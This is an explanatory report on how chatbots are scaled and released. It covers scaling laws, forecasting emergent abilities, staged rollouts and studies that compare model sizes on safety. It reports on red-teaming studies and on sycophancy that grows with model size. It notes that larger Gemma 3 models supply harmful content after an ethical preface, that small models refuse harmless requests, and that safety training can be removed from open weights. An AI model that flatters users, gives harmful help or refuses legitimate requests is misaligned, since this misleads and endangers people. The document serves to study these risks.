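# Safety risks of scaling chatbots and the case for staged rollouts

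## How a chatbot is built, scaled and released

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have learned the patterns of language, and much of what people have written down, from huge collections of text. Developers have made these models more capable mainly by making them bigger and training them longer on more text, which is called scaling. A more capable chatbot is more useful to nearly everyone, but it may also give more help to someone planning an attack or be more persuasive to someone in distress. One response is a staged rollout, in which the developer releases a new model to users in steps and decides between steps whether to continue, fix problems or stop. Whether this helps depends partly on how the models acquire their behavior.

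### From text predictor to product

Training starts with teaching a model to predict text. A developer collects text, mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this process over hundreds of billions of tokens.

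*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a filtered crawl of the web, a second and more selective web collection, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. OpenAI gave higher-quality sources more weight, so training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the crawl. GPT-3 learned abilities such as translation and arithmetic from predicting text, without a training stage devoted to either.

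A model trained only to predict text may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training, which follows the first, general stage of training, is meant to close that gap. Their version, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, had three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on them. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the assistant trained by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

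This training used very little data compared with the first stage, with about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the trial and error. About 40 contractors did the labelling. The effect was still large, and it showed that a chatbot's behaviour depends on more than its size. Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a plain GPT-3 more than a hundred times bigger.

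The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues say the model mostly picked up the preferences of their contractors and researchers.

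Developers then place the assistant inside a product and add more safeguards, which are measures inside or outside the model that block or reduce dangerous answers. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, review the options for "end-to-end" chatbots, which learn directly from examples of conversation. One common design uses a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. It checks the user's message and the draft answer, and if either looks unsafe, the product sends a canned reply. In a comparison they cite, this design did better than cleaning the training data or blocking a list of words. The same research group used posts from medical forums to build a classifier that detects requests for medical advice, and had the chatbot give those requests a stock response. Chatbots trained on clean text still sometimes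 answered abuse with aggression.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scaling involves three quantities. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The amount of training text is measured in tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, gives these figures and describes the two models as functionally similar. The design hardly changed, except in how the model relates distant tokens to each other. Comparing the two therefore illustrates the effects of scale reasonably well, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because model size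 and training data grew together.

The compute follows from the other two quantities. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the corrections brings the total to three times that, so six. Brown and colleagues therefore estimate

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

and for GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that did a billion operations a second would need around ten million years. The estimate leaves out one part of the calculation, attention, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. How much improvement each quantity buys is the business of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate prediction error to size, data and compute.

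### What counts as a high-risk output

A high-risk output is an answer that could contribute to serious harm. How concerning it is depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely the answer is. Working help with a biological weapon might be a catastrophe even if it appeared in only one conversation in ten million, while a crude joke in one out of a hundred is a nuisance. The usual measure of likelihood is the failure rate, which is the share of answers or conversations that contain a defined high-risk output. This rate means little without a written definition of what counts as high-risk.

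Such outputs come in three kinds, which go wrong for different reasons. In one, the chatbot helps a user who intends harm, for example with a weapon or a fraud. The answer is dangerous because it is correct, and the damage depends on how much it adds to what the user could have found elsewhere.

A chatbot can also harm the user through the conversation itself. It might encourage self-harm, or keep agreeing with someone whose beliefs are drifting away from reality. Dinan and colleagues call this tendency to agree the yea-sayer effect, after the early chatbot ELIZA, which reflected users' own statements back to them. They warn that such a chatbot could agree with a statement suggesting self-harm, and they cite a finding that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health.

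The remaining kind is wrong advice in an emergency, which Dinan and colleagues call the impostor effect. The user treats the chatbot as an expert in a situation where a mistake is dangerous, such as a medical question, fire, crime or natural disaster. In their example, taken from an earlier study of voice assistants, a person on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asked Apple's Siri how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for ten o'clock, which the person took to mean that drinking was fine until ten. The potential harm recorded for the exchange was death. A filter that checked only the answers would have let Siri's reply through, because the reply was not dangerous by itself.

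These categories overlap. A clumsy reply to someone who mentions suicide is both bad emergency advice and harm within the conversation, and Dinan and colleagues discuss self-harm under both categories. Their scheme has a further category for offensive content, named after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016, but most offensive remarks fall short of serious harm. It has no category for a user who wants expert help with an attack, which is understandable in a paper about chit-chat bots.

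Scaling a chatbot may reduce some risks and increase others. A model with more medical knowledge should give fewer wrong answers in an emergency, but it could also be more useful to a poisoner. Scale could help or harm a user in distress, because a model better at noticing despair may also be more convincing when it says the wrong thing. A larger chatbot could therefore be safer for most people but more dangerous when a few misuse it.

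### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to, while its propensity is how often it does that in a stated kind of use. A model can have a high capability for something and a propensity close to zero. For example, a model trained on pharmacology texts can probably reproduce the lethal doses of common medicines. In everyday use it almost never does, partly because few people ask and partly because post-training has taught it to answer worrying questions with a warning and a helpline number.

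There is good evidence for such a gap in harmless tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 could summarise computer code and answer questions about it, but needed careful prompting and usually failed to follow a simple instruction. InstructGPT did these things much more readily, although its post-training data contained very few examples of them. Most of the ability seems to have been there already, with post-training making it easier to reach. Safety training is meant to make dangerous abilities harder to reach, but this may not remove them.

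Testers measure capability by pushing the model as hard as they can, and propensity by sampling the kinds of conversations users actually have. Propensity depends on who the users are. If a model moves from a few hundred programmers to the general public, including teenagers and people in crisis, the failure rate can change without any change to the model.

### How access widens, and what can be undone

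A typical rollout has five steps, though companies skip or merge them.

| Step | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff | Nearly everything; it can retrain or shelve the model | Little, so long as the model stays inside the company |
| Outside testers | Access to the model | What the testers have seen and recorded |
| Selected customers | Access, at some cost to customers who have built products on the model | Answers those products have already given |
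| A small share of users | The new version; the developer sends these users back to the old one | Answers that this share of users has received |
| Everyone | The new version, though many people may now depend on it | Answers given at full volume |

Outside testers often do red teaming, which means they deliberately try to make the model fail before others do. If the developer then releases the model to a small, randomly chosen share of users and keeps the rest on the old version, the release also serves as an A/B test, and a difference in failure rates between the two groups suggests that the new model is the cause. The developer can stop the model from answering at any step, but cannot take back answers it has already given.

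Several of these ideas appear in Dinan and colleagues' 2021 advice to research groups. For a public demonstration, they suggest a trial with a smaller audience that roughly matches the intended one, an age limit, a password, a cap on the number of users, and the right to withdraw access if a new danger appears. They built the advice around two hypothetical cases, so it shows what careful researchers thought sensible but is not evidence of what companies do now.

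The table does not apply to the other case, a model with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Each copy runs on its owner's machine, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. The classifiers used in the original product are missing unless the owner installs them, and the owner can remove the model's safety behaviors through further training. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it.

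Dinan and colleagues still see value in open release because it lets other researchers check and build on the work. They suggest two compromises. A group can release the model only on request, which requires someone to review the requests. Or it can release several versions over time, ending with the one expected to have the greatest impact, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Each of those releases is still permanent, so a developer can only hold back versions it hasn't yet released.

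### The argument for widening access in steps

Advocates of staged rollouts argue that scaling a chatbot adds capabilities, some of them unforeseen, and that tests before release are small compared with the use that follows. They conclude that developers should widen access in steps.

The claim that larger models are more capable is the easiest to support. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt included a few worked examples. People also found it harder to tell the larger models' news articles from real ones, an ability useful for both copywriting and propaganda. Such benchmarks do not measure serious harm, so any claim that higher scores lead to it needs separate evidence.

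How much of this was unforeseen is more debatable. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* calls it surprising that GPT-3 could do tasks it was not explicitly trained on, given few or no examples, and notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. Participants in the workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* found it remarkable that such abilities emerged from scale alone. But Brown and colleagues foresaw the general direction, since they built GPT-3 to test their guess that learning from examples in the prompt would improve with model size.

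Developers can be surprised by what a model learns and by how its behavior changes with scale. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, but the model could still do some translation between French and English because about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, showing the largest GPT-3 model solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised its accuracy from 76% to 86%. The same format cut the smallest model's performance by almost 20%, so a developer who tested only that model would have rejected the format.

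Dinan and colleagues say their safety checks can reveal particular errors but can never prove that there are none. A small test is also likely to miss rare errors. Suppose one conversation per million produces a dangerous answer. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including such an answer. A service with 50 million conversations a day would produce about 50 of them daily, or 700 in two weeks. If the developer first released the model to 1% of that traffic, the expected number over two weeks would be seven.

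A staged rollout is attractive because it can result in seven cases of harm instead of 700, but this depends on several conditions. Someone has to find those seven cases among seven million conversations. The early users have to resemble the later ones, or the rate of harm measured among them will be wrong for later users. The harm has to appear within the two weeks, which is plausible for a bad medical answer but much less so for gradual dependence or a plot that takes months to prepare. The developer also has to be willing to stop the rollout. If one bad answer is enough to cause a disaster, a small first stage makes an early disaster less likely, but the developer may learn of the danger only when the disaster happens.

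## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Developers would need staged rollouts less if they could predict what a larger model will be able to do. They can accurately forecast the model's error in predicting text, but particular abilities, which matter more for safety, have been much harder to forecast.

The error is called the loss. At each position in a test text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives zero. A model's overall loss is the average of these values over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

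### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a power law in model size, in data and in compute, so long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. For size they fitted

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and it does so whether the model starts with one million parameters or 500 million.

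The exponent for compute was 0.050 when the developer divided compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The improvement is small, but it was consistent over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

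Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Later models fit this advice. By early 2022, the largest had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but most had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that this was the wrong way to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways: varying the length of training for models of fixed size, varying model size within a fixed compute budget, and fitting a formula to all the results. Each method suggested that size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the compute should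 have roughly 3.2 times the parameters and use 3.2 times the text.

Part of the disagreement comes from the learning-rate schedule, which makes parameter updates smaller as a training run nears its planned end. A model does best when this schedule matches the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they read partway through a run were worse than the models would have reached had the runs been planned to stop there. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curved as models grew. They tested the two recommendations directly by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to their own recommendation, did better than the 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the older one.

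### Gopher and Chinchilla, worked through

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues separates the loss that no model can avoid from the loss due to limited size and limited data:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, this time all of them, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is C = 6ND, as in the estimate for GPT-3.

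DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that about the same compute would give better results with a model a quarter of the size and over four times as much text. They trained that model and called it Chinchilla. The table shows the calculations for both models and for a hypothetical third with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text. The last column uses a later estimate of the constants.

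| Model | N | D | 6ND (FLOP) | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.183 | 0.086 | 1.958 | 2.031 |

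Gopher's limited training text added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.088, so its loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's.

By this count Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But under the formula, training Gopher on 17% more text would only reduce its loss to about 1.983, closing a fifth of the gap. Most of the gain therefore comes from Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training text.

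A fall of 0.057 in loss raises the typical probability given to the right token only from 13.6% to 14.4%. But these probabilities multiply along a text, so over a passage of 100 tokens Chinchilla would on average assign the real wording nearly 300 times the probability that Gopher would.

The constants themselves turned out to be shaky. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. They got

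L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

and the original constants fitted the recovered data much worse. The original team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. This made the result look far too certain: error margins as narrow as theirs would have needed some 600,000 training runs, and they had made fewer than 500.

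With the new constants, the predicted gain from Gopher to Chinchilla is 0.026, less than half the original figure. The new fit still supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for Chinchilla, although their published constants implied about 70. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

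Both sets of constants also give similar returns to scale. If a developer splits the compute well, both penalties shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). Ten times the compute then removes 30% of the avoidable loss under the older constants and 34% under the newer ones.

The older and newer constants differ more in their predictions for the hypothetical model. At a fortieth of Gopher's size, it would outperform Gopher according to the older constants but not the newer ones. Neither prediction deserves much weight, because the fitted runs used at most about 500 billion tokens and this model would need 14 trillion. Better formulas may make such extrapolation more accurate, but only to a limited extent. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula relates model size and data. On one collection of training runs, the combined formula's error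 in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but the two errors were nearly equal for the most distant predictions.

Developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately exceed it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and answering takes about two, so answering overtakes training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla, that threshold is 4.2 trillion tokens. A service handling 50 million 1,000-token conversations a day would reach it in 12 weeks.

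### The dispute over sudden abilities

These formulas predict a model's loss, not its skill at chemistry, persuasion or finding flaws in software. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla. That was already above the 63.4% that human forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A developer who knew only the two models' losses could have guessed that the average would rise, but not by how much or which subjects would fall.

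Ganguli and colleagues (2022) examined this mismatch in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Their clearest example is GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. They argued that this combination is awkward for safety because predictable loss gives companies the confidence to pay for a bigger model, while neither they nor its users may know about a harmful ability until somebody happens to ask for it.

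Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many more such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, did no better than chance. Google's PaLM, trained with about five times as much, did. Anyone who looked only at the earlier models would have concluded that scaling did not help with this task.

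Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 70% per token this rises to 3%, at 80% to 11% and at 90% to 35%. The model's accuracy per token improves in equal steps, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic became a gradual rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed in one large collection of tasks appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice.

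This reply is convincing about many of the charts, but it is less reassuring about safety, because harsh scoring is often realistic. One error can stop a program from running or make a long procedure fail. If a dangerous task has ten steps and the model has to get them all right, its usefulness to an attacker could rise as abruptly as the exact-match score, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that large models can have no emergent abilities, and their approach of measuring partial success in smaller models can give some warning.

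A developer can only use that warning if someone has thought of the ability and written a sensitive test for it. The model that solves 0.6% of the ten-token problems would get none right on more than half of 100-problem tests, and the tester would probably record that it lacks the ability. The average loss would not show the ability either. The French text that slipped past OpenAI's filter made up about one part in 4,000 of GPT-2's training data. If a larger model's loss on French fell from 4 to 3, its average loss over a similar mix of text would fall by only 0.00025, less than a hundredth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The loss curve can therefore stay smooth while something the developer never measured changes a lot.

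### Forecasting one ability at a time

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A model earns the point if it assigns a higher probability to the right option than to each of the wrong ones. The probability of the right option may grow quite predictably with scale, but the score also depends on the probabilities of a few particular wrong options. A larger model might raise the right answer from 20% to 30% and still lose the point because a wrong answer rose from 15% to 35%.

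Later work has improved forecasts for abilities that already have a test. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) relates accuracy to training compute and the amount of text supplied with the question. Its formula worked well for long-context versions of Meta's Llama-2, but these models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), from New York University, starts from the observation that no single curve fits every task, since some improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a task's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and the model's losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. That is accurate enough to plan a training run. However, the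 method needs earlier accuracy figures, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has been testing during training.

For safety, it may be more useful to forecast the highest scores models can reach than the average, since one well-tuned model is enough to cause harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scaling laws for task performance have been noisier and less reliable than those for loss. It instead estimates the highest scores that models of very different origins reach after post-training for a given amount of compute. Better post-training could later make these estimates too low, so the paper checks how stable they are over time.

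### How fast capability and compute have grown

A single benchmark is a poor long-term measure of progress, because models tend to reach the top score within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Index |
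|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The scores are uncertain by roughly three points either way for recent models and more for old ones. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth was 6 points a year among models without the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced with its o1 series. The best score began to climb faster in about April 2024, some months before the o1 models came out, so reasoning training is unlikely to explain all of the faster growth, though Epoch AI notes that the speedup and the arrival of reasoning models roughly coincide.

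By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work, and none of the six met the standard it sets for employees. A high index score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do any particular job, including a dangerous one. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do more harm with such a model.

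Training compute for leading models has also grown, and Epoch AI estimates the long-run rate at four to five times a year. It estimates that GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train in 2019, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ in 2020, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. The later figures are rough because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute when it released the model, and other companies have been similarly secretive.

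Capability can increase without a bigger training run. GPT-5, released less than six months after GPT-4.5, scored 12 points higher. Yet in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), analysts at Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute in total to train GPT-5, because more post-training on a smaller model had become a better use of resources. They expected this to be temporary.

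### Why size alone is a poor guide

Within a family of models, capability still rises with size. Meta's four original LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, score 96, 100, 107 and 110 on the index, in order of size. Across families, a smaller model can be more capable. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scores 131, while Falcon-180B, released 18 months earlier with more than six times as many parameters, scores 112. The margins of error do not overlap. Likely reasons include longer training, better data and better post-training. A rule that selected models for extra testing by parameter count would have chosen Falcon-180B over the more capable Gemma 3.

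DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models show how much post-training can add. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and built both on the same base model, so they have the same number of parameters. R1's further training rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the model learned to write out long reasoning before answering. R1 scores 139.7 on the index, and V3 scores 133.1.

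The compute a model uses while answering is called inference compute or test-time compute, and writing out its working uses more of it. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a 500-token reply uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of working, including failed attempts and corrections, it uses about a hundred times as much. The extra working makes a correct answer to a hard problem more likely without changing the model's parameters.

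Companies now sell reasoning effort as a setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, ran GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels and plotted the score and cost of each. At the highest level, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) relays the firm's measurements for Fable 5.2, which averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

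A model's safeguards also cannot be inferred from its size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Someone testing a model before release can probably go wrong more easily with the effort setting. A model that fails a dangerous task in one short attempt may succeed when given an hour, so the result holds only for the effort level tested. If the developer later raises the limit, or a customer builds a program that lets the model retry repeatedly, users get a more capable system with the same parameters and training compute.

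## What changes when only size, data or compute changes

GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 differ in size, data, post-training and compute, so comparing them shows little about how any one of these affects safety. To isolate the effect of size, data or compute, researchers need models that differ in only one of the three and are otherwise as similar as possible. Most such comparisons use open-weight models, which are smaller than the leading chatbots. The results depend heavily on which risk the researchers measured.

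### What a fair comparison needs

The basic design is to give the same test to models of several sizes from one family. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, all with the same data and training recipe. Pythia, a set of 16 research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, comes close, because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. Models in commercial families are less closely matched. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but these also differ in architecture and training settings.

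A steady trend across only a few model sizes can appear by chance. If size had no effect, three scores would still rise or fall steadily one time in three, while five would do so only one time in 60. Most of the comparisons Canale reviews have between two and five sizes.

Differences in post-training are harder to deal with. Canale cites a benchmark study in which resistance to attack was unrelated to size within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the training procedure and data mattered more. The models in some families also share little except a name. DeepSeek published seven models under the R1 label, but only the largest, with 671 billion parameters, is R1 itself. DeepSeek made the other six, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

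The effect of a model's age can also be mistaken for the effect of its size. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Among open-weight models, size and release date were the main determinants of safety, so comparing an old small model with a new large one mixes the two effects. The developer matters as well, since the typical open-weight model violated medical ethics in 73% of cases and the typical proprietary one in 24%.

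Few teams can read tens of thousands of answers by hand, so they have another language model grade them, and the result depends on which model they choose. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) had two such judges grade the same answers from 20 models. One rated 75% of the answers safe on average and the other 96%, but they ranked the models in nearly the same order. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare model sizes but not to estimate an absolute failure rate.

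### The early findings

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a superstition or popular misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million. The researchers suggested that training rewards models for predicting what people write, which includes many false beliefs, so a model that predicts better reproduces those beliefs more faithfully.

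The test was somewhat biased against large models, because more than half of its questions were left over after a filter removed those the largest GPT-3 reliably got right. Other model families showed the same trend, which suggests that the filter explains only part of it. The prompt also mattered. In a later comparison that Canale cites, larger models did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt set them up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

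*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each prompt began with a short biography in which the user revealed an opinion, for example on politics, and then asked a question to which that opinion was relevant. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer. Models with 52 billion parameters did so for over 90% of the questions about philosophy and about research on language. Models without post-training were also sycophantic, and training on human preferences did not remove the tendency.

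Ganguli and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They paid people to try to make models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters say harmful things. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while plain text predictors showed no clear trend. With only three sizes, neither result is strong evidence on its own, but the difference between them is informative because the sizes and the task were the same. It suggests that size helped only after post-training had trained the models to avoid harmful responses.

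The finding that larger models give more false answers seems to have reversed, but the finding that they agree more with the user has held. Canale tested the Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no post-training, on TruthfulQA and on Perez and colleagues' sycophancy questions. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of false answers fell from 53% to 12%, while the share that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%, mostly on political questions.

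Two things make the fall in false answers less impressive. Canale gave the models two answers to choose from, so the smallest one, at 53%, did no better than chance. The TruthfulQA questions have also been on the web since 2021, and he did not check whether they were in Qwen2.5's training data. The sycophancy result has a different weakness, because its 2,000 test items come from only 55 distinct questions.

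### Recent models go in both directions

Google's Gemma 3 is the clearest recent case in which larger models gave more unsafe answers. Deniz and colleagues tested all four sizes of the model on newly generated prompts, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table converts their scores into failure rates.

| Failure | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to a harmful request | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
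| Refusal of a harmless request | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong answer to a factual question | 53.6% | 25.8% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Leak of personal data from a supplied document | 70.2% | 76.1% | 62.5% | 74.6% |

The same four models therefore became less safe with harmful requests and more reliable on facts, while their handling of personal data showed no trend. The safety test had 1,768 prompts, so its sampling error is under two percentage points either way. That is too small to explain the rise from 6.2% to 14.5%, but it could easily explain the slight fall between 12B and 27B.

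Deniz and colleagues read answers to a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model would add an ethical preface and then supply the harmful content in full. A little of the smallest model's apparent safety comes from caution, since it also refused more harmless requests. Some may come from incompetence, because a judge is less likely to consider a muddled answer dangerous.

A developer using an older, fixed set of public tests would have missed all this, because the four models scored between 92.2% and 93.3% on those tests.

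Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which sharpens the comparison but means the rates do not describe ordinary use. They also report conflicting figures for the 27B model without explaining the difference. Their main results put it at 85.5% safe, but their comparison of judges puts it at 13.5% under what they describe as the same primary judge. The lower figure would make the decline in safety with model size far steeper, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its magnitude.

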